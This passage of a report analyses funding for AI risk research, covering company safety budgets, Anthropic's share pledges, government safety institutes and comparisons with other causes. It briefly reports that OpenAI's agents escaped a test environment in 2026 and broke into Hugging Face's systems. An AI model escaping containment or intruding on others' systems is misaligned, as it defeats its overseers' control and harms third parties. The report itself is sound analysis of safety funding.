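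Doubling wages to estimate total spending is the weakest step. The factor of 2 is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using those ratios instead changes the central estimate to $26 million or $53 million. The true figure may well have been higher, because a company with its own data centres can give its researchers much more computing power than either nonprofit could afford.

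Anthropic had 164 employees when that estimate was made and has about 5,300 now. If the same share of them worked on safety (6% to 24%) at the same $600,000 each, its safety research would cost between $190 million and $780 million a year. The share has probably fallen as the company hired people to sell and support its products, but each researcher probably costs more now. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times what any grantmaker except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. An estimate that the world spends only a few hundred million dollars a year on AI safety may therefore leave out a large part of the total.

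Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Even a full published budget would not show how much of the money served each purpose.

A lack of cash does not limit Anthropic's safety budget either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing before it sold shares to the public, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. He also thinks that Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

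Companies are more open about what they give to outsiders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety fund of just over $10 million, which now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, though the computing may cost Nvidia less than that to provide. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have contributed to a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute, but nobody has published how much each company gave.

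### Wealth held in AI shares

The rise in AI companies' value could lead to much larger sums. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable money that depends on Anthropic's shares into a company fund, employees' gifts and the founders' pledges. The table adds the OpenAI Foundation and values all the Anthropic shares at $87.64, their closing price on 23 November.

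| Holding | Value | Status | Set aside for AI risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | The foundation owns it and has begun making grants | A part of $130 million or more in "AI resilience" grants |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but given no timetable for payments | No amount announced |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | $70 billion | Most employees cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 | Each donor decides |
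| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding | Undecided |

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Its AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Even if the whole $130 million went to model safety, it would be 0.1% of the value of the foundation's stake.

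Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October and gave it 5% of the company's shares. The possible uses it mentioned were large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Safety research was not among them, since Anthropic pays for that itself. Its other recent commitments are also for other purposes: $200 million for AI's effects on work, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The $40 million it has given to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending rather than research funding.

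About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Many will probably give through donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. It estimates that, including these pledges, about 20% of its shares will go to the public good (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

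Berger told Smith (2026), in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that American philanthropy might grow by about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He was relying on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed $370 billion in new charitable assets and yearly giving of 10% of that, or $37 billion. The four holdings in the table come to about $390 billion, so her asset figure is plausible, at least for now. The 10% is harder to defend, because founders who cannot sell their shares for up to a year would have to keep a non-binding promise and then give at twice the 5% a year that American law requires of private foundations.

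The forecast covers every cause, from hospitals to animal welfare, and Berger has said that nobody knows how the new donors will divide their money. Even a small share would transform AI risk research. One twentieth of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, as much as all the grantmakers in Manifund's bulletin combined expect to give in 2026. But Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for poor households and wild animals were preparing for the same windfall, and a historian of philanthropy told him that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their wealth.

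### What a fall in share prices would do

The value of these pledges changes daily with Anthropic's share price. At about $95 a share, the company's fund and its employees' gifts, including the company match, were worth $156 billion. Two trading days later, at $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. A $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion, nearly three times what all the grantmakers gave in 2025.

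The Public Benefit Fund can grow faster than Anthropic's share price, because the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. At $83, the fund's 5% stake was worth $70 billion. If the share price rose 50% to $124.50, a 7% stake would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice as much.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if the next wave of funding for AI risk research comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would cut the budget for checking AI companies just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The nonprofit in the title is Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient Giving. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into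 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Whether the need for funding would grow depends on why the shares fell. If investors sold because an AI system had caused a disaster, the field would lose money when the need was greatest. If they sold because progress had stalled, the danger would be less urgent and a smaller budget would do less harm. A fall caused by high interest rates or excessive borrowing would reduce funding without changing the danger.

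Current funding is less exposed than this future money. Most of what Coefficient Giving has distributed came from Moskovitz's and Tuna's Facebook fortune, and grants that run for two or three years would keep organisations such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI funded through a short slump. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so some of their future giving may depend on the stake's value. Coefficient Giving has tried to keep its finances separate from the companies its policy work could affect. When it invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Astralis, which expects to provide about 5% of the 2026 total, goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

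## Government funding

Before 2020, almost no public money went specifically to AI risk research, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the European Research Council and the UK's research councils are not known to have run a programme dedicated to it. Governments now spend well over $100 million a year on work related to the safety of advanced AI, but most of that pays for institutes that test models, write standards or enforce rules.

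### Before 2020

In Farquhar's count, the Future of Life Institute paid for almost all the technical research at universities up to 2016. The clearest publicly funded exception is a European Research Council grant to Nick Bostrom for a project on ethical decisions involving catastrophic threats, of which AI was only one. The council normally capped grants of that type at €2.5 million over five years, so counting the whole grant would add at most about €0.5 million a year.

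Some public money reached the field without anyone recording it. For example, the NSF's general fellowships support about 2,000 new graduate students a year, and a student who used one to study how to control advanced AI would not appear in any count of AI risk funding. Estimates of what universities contributed in 2023, apart from earmarked programmes, range from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much ordinary computer science they include. A cautious guess is about $1 million.

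### Why general AI budgets do not count

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its biggest single area of investment in that period. The UK government's examples of AI projects that UKRI has supported include a system that detects faults on the railways and a brain atlas for trials of Alzheimer's treatments, neither of which is related to human extinction.

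Research on verification and on robustness, meaning how reliably a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, is harder to dismiss because some of it would help to control a dangerous system. Universities do so much of this work that counting even a small fraction of its funding could match what philanthropists spend. The total therefore depends heavily on the fraction counted. If 1% of UKRI's AI money were as useful as dedicated AI risk research, it would add £4 million a year. At 15% it would add £60 million, as much as the UK's AI Security Institute was due to receive in 2026/27.

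Nobody has a good way to decide whether to count 1% or 15% of a general AI budget as existential risk research. Governments also increase these budgets for reasons such as economic policy, so including them could make concern about existential risk appear to rise when it hasn't. Counting only research whose stated aim is to reduce existential risk misses some useful work, but it better shows how much governments have chosen to spend on the problem.

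### The first earmarked programmes

The NSF opened its first earmarked programme in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years to American universities and nonprofits. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The NSF expected to make up to five small and four large awards at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if every award were the maximum size. It later announced $10.9 million of awards.

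Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme, so taxpayers paid for about three quarters of it. If the NSF spread that gift evenly, the $10 million counted as government money in 2024 included $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme's rules barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals.

The programme only partly fits the definition of AI risk research. It invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models, and on systems that end up "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the worry about losing control of AI. But its description never mentions extinction, and its examples come from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard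 tasks. The second exclusion is sensible because some safety benchmarks closely track general capability.

The British government started with a much larger sum, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That was more than twice the roughly $46 million Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety in 2023, although it was unclear how many years the £100 million was meant to cover. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

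The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund high-risk science, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to build a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will act, state precisely what counts as safe there, and then prove that the system's actions stay within those limits. This is verification research, but it belongs in the count because ARIA funds it to make very capable AI safe. Counting ARIA's overall budget would overstate this spending, because the £184 million that DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, gave ARIA in 2025/26 covers all of the agency's work.

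The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It is now a pooled fund of more than £27 million, including contributions from AI companies. It offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million, and some applicants can also get computing power. Canada's AI safety institute is also a partner, so adding the project's budget to those of the two institutes would count some money twice. Earlier in 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, with grants of up to £200,000.

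### Institute budgets in 2025 and 2026

The table separates grants to researchers from the budgets of institutes and regulators. The sums cover different periods, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Body or programme | Public commitment | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million in 2026/27, before new money | Testing, in-house research, staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards, staff |
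| EU AI Office | About €46 million when it began in 2024 | Regulation |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Research and testing |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Testing and advice to government |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | Research grants |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | Research grants |
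| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years, a quarter of it private | Research grants |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Research grants |

The four grant programmes total about $140 million, which is less than $30 million a year when spread over five years. Mostly private grantmakers gave $566 million in 2025. The institutes also do their own research, but they don't publish budgets that would show how researchers' time is split between developing new methods and checking companies' upcoming releases.

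DSIT (2025) planned to cut the UK institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. The cut would have been larger after inflation, while the ministry's total research budget was to grow in real terms.

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, or $161 million at the rate given in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. If it were spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

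The same announcement contained £165 million to protect against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes. Most of this £295 million would go towards using AI to find diseases or software flaws, and little would pay for research on whether AI systems themselves can be controlled. Adding it to the institute's £120 million and reporting £415 million for "AI security" would therefore overstate the funding for that research.

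The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work for fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre.

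The administration wants to spend more on the centre in fiscal 2027, even though it proposed heavy cuts to the rest of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million, up from $11 million. Part of the increase would pay for tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. But the request also lists faster AI innovation and American "marketplace dominance" among its purposes, so only some of the $28 million would count as spending on AI risk, and even less as research.

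Congress has considered several other figures. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million, partly for research grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. A separate bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, which would allow Congress to provide the money later but not guarantee it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Funding levels were still unsettled in November, and the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

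The EU AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, and most of its staff do legal, policy and supervisory work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help in assessing risks, including loss of control. That contract is closer to AI risk research than the rest of the office's budget, although its purpose is to help the office apply the law. Regulation may also lead companies to spend far more on safety than the regulator costs, but public budgets would not include that spending.

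### Why governments might spend too little

Lower existential risk is a global public good. If American research prevents a catastrophe, people in Brazil and Indonesia benefit whether or not their governments helped pay for the research. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride by leaving the expense to others.

A simple model shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose that each doubling of *G*, all governments' combined spending on the research, reduces the risk by the same amount. The next dollar is then worth *kV*/*G* to the world, where *V* is the value the world places on avoiding the catastrophe and *k* measures how productive the research is. Spending is socially optimal when the next dollar produces one dollar of benefit, which happens at *G* = *kV*.

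A government that considers only its own citizens counts only their share of *V*. If the country with the most to gain has a quarter of *V*, it stops spending when *G* reaches *kV*/4. At that point, every other country would gain less than a dollar from another dollar of spending, so it pays nothing. Total spending is therefore a quarter of the optimum. If the optimum were $4 billion a year, governments would spend $1 billion, all of it from that one country.

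Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of the American centre, even though the US economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so the US should have more to gain and should pay more. Britain may want influence over a technology that mostly foreign companies build, or its ministers may be more worried. Testing models also protects the country that pays for it, for instance by revealing a threat to its own hospitals or power grid.

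Free riding probably explains which research governments fund better than it explains how much they spend. The British and American governments both stress national security and economic advantage in their announcements. A government gets those benefits even if no other country contributes. Research on controlling AI systems more capable than today's gives it no such advantage, because other countries can read the results for free.

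The benefits of this research may also come after the politicians who funded it have left office, and if it works, voters see only that nothing happened. The UK Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year about halves the value of a benefit that arrives in twenty years. At that rate, spending a little to prevent a very large loss could still be worthwhile, but politicians face elections much sooner. This explanation is weaker if dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, because the ministers who set the budget could still be in office.

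In the US it is also unclear who is responsible for the problem. The centre's parent agency mainly develops measurements and technical standards, and the House committee's instructions to it for 2027 also cover wildfires and adulterated honey. In 2026 the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, and a White House official spoke of coordination problems, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Britain, by contrast, has had one body with a clear remit since 2023, which may have made it easier for ministers to increase the budget.

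### Evidence and public demand

Small public budgets might reflect reasonable caution. Governments spend taxes, which people are required to pay, so they have more reason than private donors to wait for evidence and public support. Before 2020, the case for AI risk research rested mostly on theoretical arguments about systems that did not exist, so a science agency that funded cancer research instead was not obviously making a mistake.

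Governments have since responded to the evidence with some additional funding. Hürriyet Daily News links the pressure on governments in 2026 to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Britain's extra £120 million came within months of those incidents. In the US, the House science committee voted unanimously to give the centre a permanent basis in law, but postponed the decision on funding. Obernolte conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Legislators have a reason to start with $20 million if they don't know what another $80 million would achieve.

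Political demand can also pull funding towards goals other than reducing existential risk. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for NIST's AI work to be fully funded, including research on testing and on how models work, and called this critical to keeping America's edge in AI. A government that met this request in full might pay for much useful testing and still neglect research whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction.

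Waiting for evidence works best when early failures are survivable and someone is looking for them. Testing for them costs money, and voters and legislators can act only on results they see. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes the American centre as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Low demand for spending in the US is therefore weak evidence that more spending would be wasted.

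## Comparisons with spending on other problems

In 2016, AI risk research received about a seventh of what foundations gave the following year for work on nuclear weapons, and about an eighth of NASA's budget for protecting the Earth from asteroids. By 2025, it was receiving more than either. Climate philanthropy and research on neglected diseases still get several times as much, and companies and investors put about a thousand times as much into AI itself.

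### Spending at two dates

No source gives spending on capability research separately, so the table uses total corporate investment in AI, which also pays for much that isn't research.

| Problem | 2015 to 2017 | Latest | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk research | $6.6 million (2016) | $566 million (2025) | Mostly research at first; later grants also cover policy and training |
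| AI capability | $33.8 billion (2016) | $582 billion (2025) | All corporate investment |
| Climate change mitigation | $900 million (2015) | $6 billion (2024) | All spending by foundations |
| Nuclear security | $48 million (2017) | About $30 million (since 2023) | All philanthropic spending |
| Biosecurity | No comparable total | $150 million (2026) | All grants, from Coefficient Giving only |
| Planetary defence | $50 million (2016) | At least $300 million (2026) | All spending by NASA |
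| Neglected diseases | About $4.3 billion a year (2013 to 2022 average) | About $4.1 billion (2024) | Research only |

Only the earlier AI risk figure, from Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, includes company safety teams. The table may therefore understate growth, although the later figure also covers a wider range of work, which makes growth look larger.

Estimates of climate philanthropy depend heavily on which donors are counted. ClimateWorks' *New report finds still less than 2% of global philanthropic giving* gives nearly $900 million for leading foundations in 2015. In the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks gives the matching figure for 2024 as $6 billion. Including individual donors raises the 2024 total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of all giving worldwide, according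 to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). Comparing the 2015 figure with the top of that range would show twentyfold growth, although foundation giving grew less than sevenfold. Whether or not individual donors are included, AI risk funding has grown faster than climate giving. Foundations gave about 270 times as much to climate work in 2015 as the whole AI risk field spent that year. Their climate giving in 2024 was about 11 times what AI risk grantmakers gave in 2025.

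Nuclear security is the only problem in the table that has lost a large part of its philanthropic funding. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) lists 203 grants on nuclear issues in 2017, worth $48.1 million. The same index showed $37 million for 2018, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the main funders. The MacArthur Foundation then left the field. Its *Nuclear Challenges* records $100 million of grants from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year, and a final $30 million from 2021 to 2023. After it left, the remaining funders gave roughly $30 million a year in total. Governments also spend money to prevent nuclear war. 80,000 Hours has guessed that spending from all sources is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, so philanthropy may be only about 1% of the total.

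Biosecurity spending is the hardest to measure, because most spending on infectious disease has other aims. Rich countries provided $71 billion for global health research between 2007 and 2023, and 33% of it went to emerging infectious diseases, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. That averages about $1.4 billion a year, nine times the $150 million from Coefficient Giving shown in the table. But the total includes the surge in COVID-19 funding, and much of the money paid for vaccines and treatments that any health ministry would want. Coefficient Giving's spending is closer in purpose to AI risk research, but it comes from one funder.

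The neglected disease figures come from G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research funding for diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the 2023 total at $4.17 billion, almost $150 million below the average of the previous decade. Malaria research received roughly $0.7 billion of the 2023 total. Total funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

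Research on neglected diseases gets about seven times as much as AI risk grantmakers give, but most of that money comes from governments. Philanthropists gave $929 million in 2023, which is 1.6 times the AI risk total of $566 million for 2025. A large total can also hide gaps. The survey found that research on trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, received nothing in 2023. AI risk could likewise include important questions that nobody is paid to study.

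All these sums are small compared with total charitable giving. Americans gave $617.2 billion in 2025, including $117 billion from foundations (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard,' Americans gave a record*). Grants for AI risk equal less than 0.1% of the $617.2 billion, though some of the grantmakers are outside the United States.

### What another cause's budget says about the right amount

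Comparing AI risk spending with spending on another problem helps show how much is enough only if the other problem's budget is about right. Planetary defence gives a reason to doubt that such budgets are. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but provided no money for it. For the next several years NASA spent under $4 million a year on the search, and by January 2019 it had found only about 40% of these asteroids.

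The budget then rose fortyfold in a decade, from $3.7 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, notes that the arguments for the search had hardly changed since 2005 and attributes the growth mainly to politics. Two of the increases came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. A later increase paid for a spacecraft to test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid. Congress funded it before NASA had formally asked, probably because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new mission. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 probably had little to do with the growth, since the White House had already decided to request more money.

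NASA's planetary defence spending currently goes mostly to one telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2024, of which $255.7 million was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress provided $300 million for the telescope alone in fiscal 2026. NASA's supplement projected that the budget for the whole programme would fall to $81 million by fiscal 2028, after most of the spending on the telescope was over. Spending on AI risk research could therefore go from twice as much as spending on planetary defence to seven times as much without increasing.

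### AI research funding in 2015 and 2016

Comparing AI risk research with AI research in general avoids some of these difficulties, because the two fields hire from the same pool of people and risk research tries to make safe the systems that AI research produces. The usual early figures come from AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017). In 2015 the NSF spent $194.58 million through its Information and Intelligent Systems division, the part of its computer science directorate that covers AI. Farquhar's total for AI risk research that year was $3.28 million, about 1/59 of that amount.

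Both numbers mainly describe research, so the comparison is reasonable within limits. But the division also funds work on how people use computers and how to organise information. Two researchers quoted by AI Impacts assumed that a third of the division's money went to the programme closest to AI in 2011. On that assumption, the ratio would be about 1 to 20. But the NSF is only one US agency, and the figure leaves out companies, the military and every other government. A full count of AI research in 2015 would almost certainly raise the second number in the ratio far above 59.

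The gap is much larger in a second comparison, with investment in AI start-ups. Investors made about $5 billion of equity deals with these firms in 2016, according to data from the research firm CB Insights that AI Impacts cites. That is about 760 times Farquhar's $6.56 million. However, a research grant pays for research, while an investment in a start-up pays for salespeople, offices and advertising as well as engineers, often for several years, and the investor expects a profit. CB Insights also included firms that applied existing AI methods to fields such as healthcare and marketing. If a tenth of the money had gone to developing new AI methods, that amount would have been about 76 times Farquhar's figure.

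The $5 billion also omits a great deal of capability research because it covers only start-ups. It excludes what Google spent on its own laboratories, even though Farquhar's total for safety work includes the safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Brain.

Extending the second ratio to the present is easy to get wrong because the sources for 2016 and 2025 count different deals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies at $344.66 billion in 2025, about 610 times the $566 million from AI risk grantmakers. Comparing this with the 2016 figure of 760, which is based on CB Insights data, makes the gap seem hardly to have narrowed. The wider measure in the table, which adds mergers, public share offerings and minority stakes, comes to about $33.8 billion for 2016, nearly seven times what CB Insights found. Using that measure for both years, the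 gap narrows from about 5,200 to 1 in 2016 to about 1,000 to 1 in 2025.

AI risk funding has grown roughly five times as fast as investment in AI, while the gap in dollars has widened from about $34 billion to about $581 billion. Neither fact shows whether the field is more neglected than it was. Investment can include mergers, for example, which may move billions between shareholders without paying for any research. The comparison with public spending is less extreme. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, or $1.7 billion a year. That is three times the AI risk total for 2025, though many of the contracts were presumably for using AI rather than improving it.

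### Dung beetles and ice cream

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes a chart of how many academic papers a database listed on several topics. The database listed far more papers on dung beetles and on *Star Trek* than on human extinction, and both comparisons have become well known.

The chart is good evidence that universities do not divide their attention according to how much is at stake, so many academics would not necessarily be studying human extinction even if it were a serious possibility. The chart is a weaker measure of neglect, because a search for papers on human extinction misses most research on nuclear winter, pandemics and asteroid impacts, which seldom uses the phrase. Dung beetles are also easy to study and useful to farmers, because they bury manure and improve the soil. A count of papers cannot show what the next paper on extinction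 would achieve, and a hundred more essays on the subject might do less for human survival than one good method for detecting new viruses.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it. He put the ice cream market at about $60 billion and spending aimed at existential risk at around $100 million, a ratio of 600 to 1. The second figure depends on his decision to leave out most climate and biosecurity budgets, since little of that money goes to the threats that could end civilisation.

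Ord's comparison shows that the world could afford to spend far more on AI risk research. Spending $1 billion a year would not be a crushing burden, since people spend sixty times as much on ice cream. But the contrast partly reflects free riding, because people have to pay for their own ice cream but can benefit from research that others fund. The comparison does not show that ice cream buyers are making a mistake, or that taxing that money and giving it to researchers would reduce the danger.

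The ice cream comparison would also stay true for a very long time. In 2025, AI risk grantmakers alone gave more than five times Ord's figure of $100 million, and the ice cream market was still about a hundred times larger than their grants. Ord did suggest a target of raising the world's spending at least a hundredfold, until it exceeds what people spend on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% of world output in the longer term. But comparing spending with the ice cream market doesn't help us judge whether the hundredth increase would do as much good as the first.

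### How much of AI research is about safety

Publication counts are the closest thing to a measurement of the ratio between safety and capability work. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That count includes bias auditing, so the share for existential risk must be lower. The share of money is probably lower still, because a team can write a safety paper by testing a finished model, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AI companies also keep many of their capability results secret, so publication counts overstate safety's share of research. However, safety researchers benefit somewhat from capability spending, since they need advanced models to study.

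In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not derive the fraction from an estimate of what each dollar would achieve, and the spending would cover more than existential risk. A target of one third is easy to understand, which helps it politically, but it would also give companies a strong reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety.

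OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%.

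Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly because the company based it on its computing power in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fixed amount equal to 20% at the start falls to under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Pledging a share of future computing power would avoid this problem but cost far more.

Some recent writing uses a figure of 5% for safety research's share of computing power, which comes from a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions, and the 5% is not based on any company's accounts. The main scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe if the company makes no changes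 is also an assumption.

The model is more useful for showing how much computing power a higher ratio would take from other uses. If Bengio's one third applied to computing power instead of money, and customers kept their 45%, safety would need about 18% of the total and capability research would fall from 50% to 37%. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research depends on the square root of the computing power it gets, so at any given level of capability it would be about 14% slower. If the extra computing power came from customers instead, and capability research kept its 50%, safety would need 25% and customers' share would fall from 45% to 25%.

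Gan finds that whether it is cheaper to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends partly on whether the company could switch its research computing power straight to serving customers once it has finished developing its most advanced systems. If it could, delay would be expensive, and the computing power should come from customers. If it could not, delay would harm customers little, and capability research should give up some of its share too. The case for cutting capability research is also stronger when research already takes a large share. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. In the model, that is enough to make capability research the cheaper source whether or not the company could make the switch.

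These comparisons don't establish a correct ratio. If the best safety projects lacked people rather than computers, and a company gave them a third of its chips, many of those chips would sit idle.

### Spending and the burden of disease

Medical researchers have a more systematic way to compare budgets with needs. They measure how much harm each disease does (its burden), usually in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with time spent in more severe illness counting for more. They plot research funding against burden for many diseases and fit a line. Diseases above the line get more funding than their burden predicts, and those below it get less.

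In a 1999 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the burden of 29 diseases with the 1996 grants for each from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Funding had a correlation of 0.62 with disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), 0.40 with deaths, and a negligible correlation with the number of people who had the disease. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received generous funding relative to every measure that correlated with funding. Chronic lung disease and peptic ulcers received relatively little. For several other diseases, whether funding seemed generous depended on which measure the researchers used.

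The method can only show that a disease gets less funding relative to its burden than other diseases do. If the National Institutes of Health had doubled every grant, the same diseases would still have been below the line, so the plot could not show whether the whole budget was much too small. The method also does not account for whether scientists have promising ideas, and a disease might deserve less funding than its burden predicts because nobody knows what to try next.

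A simpler version divides research spending by deaths. The figures below are for 2023. The death tolls are estimates from the World Health Organization and UNAIDS, and the funding figures for HIV and malaria are calculated from the yearly changes reported by Impact Global Health.

| Disease | Research funding | Deaths | Research dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | About $1.3 billion | 630,000 | About $2,000 |
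| Malaria | About $0.7 billion | 597,000 | About $1,200 |
| Tuberculosis | $0.8 billion | 1.25 million | About $640 |

About 160,000 of the people who died had both HIV and tuberculosis, and they are counted in both rows. Even with this overlap, tuberculosis gets roughly a third as much funding per death as HIV. HIV would kill many more people if earlier research had not produced effective drugs, so the gap may be less unfair than it looks. High spending per death can be a sign that past spending succeeded.

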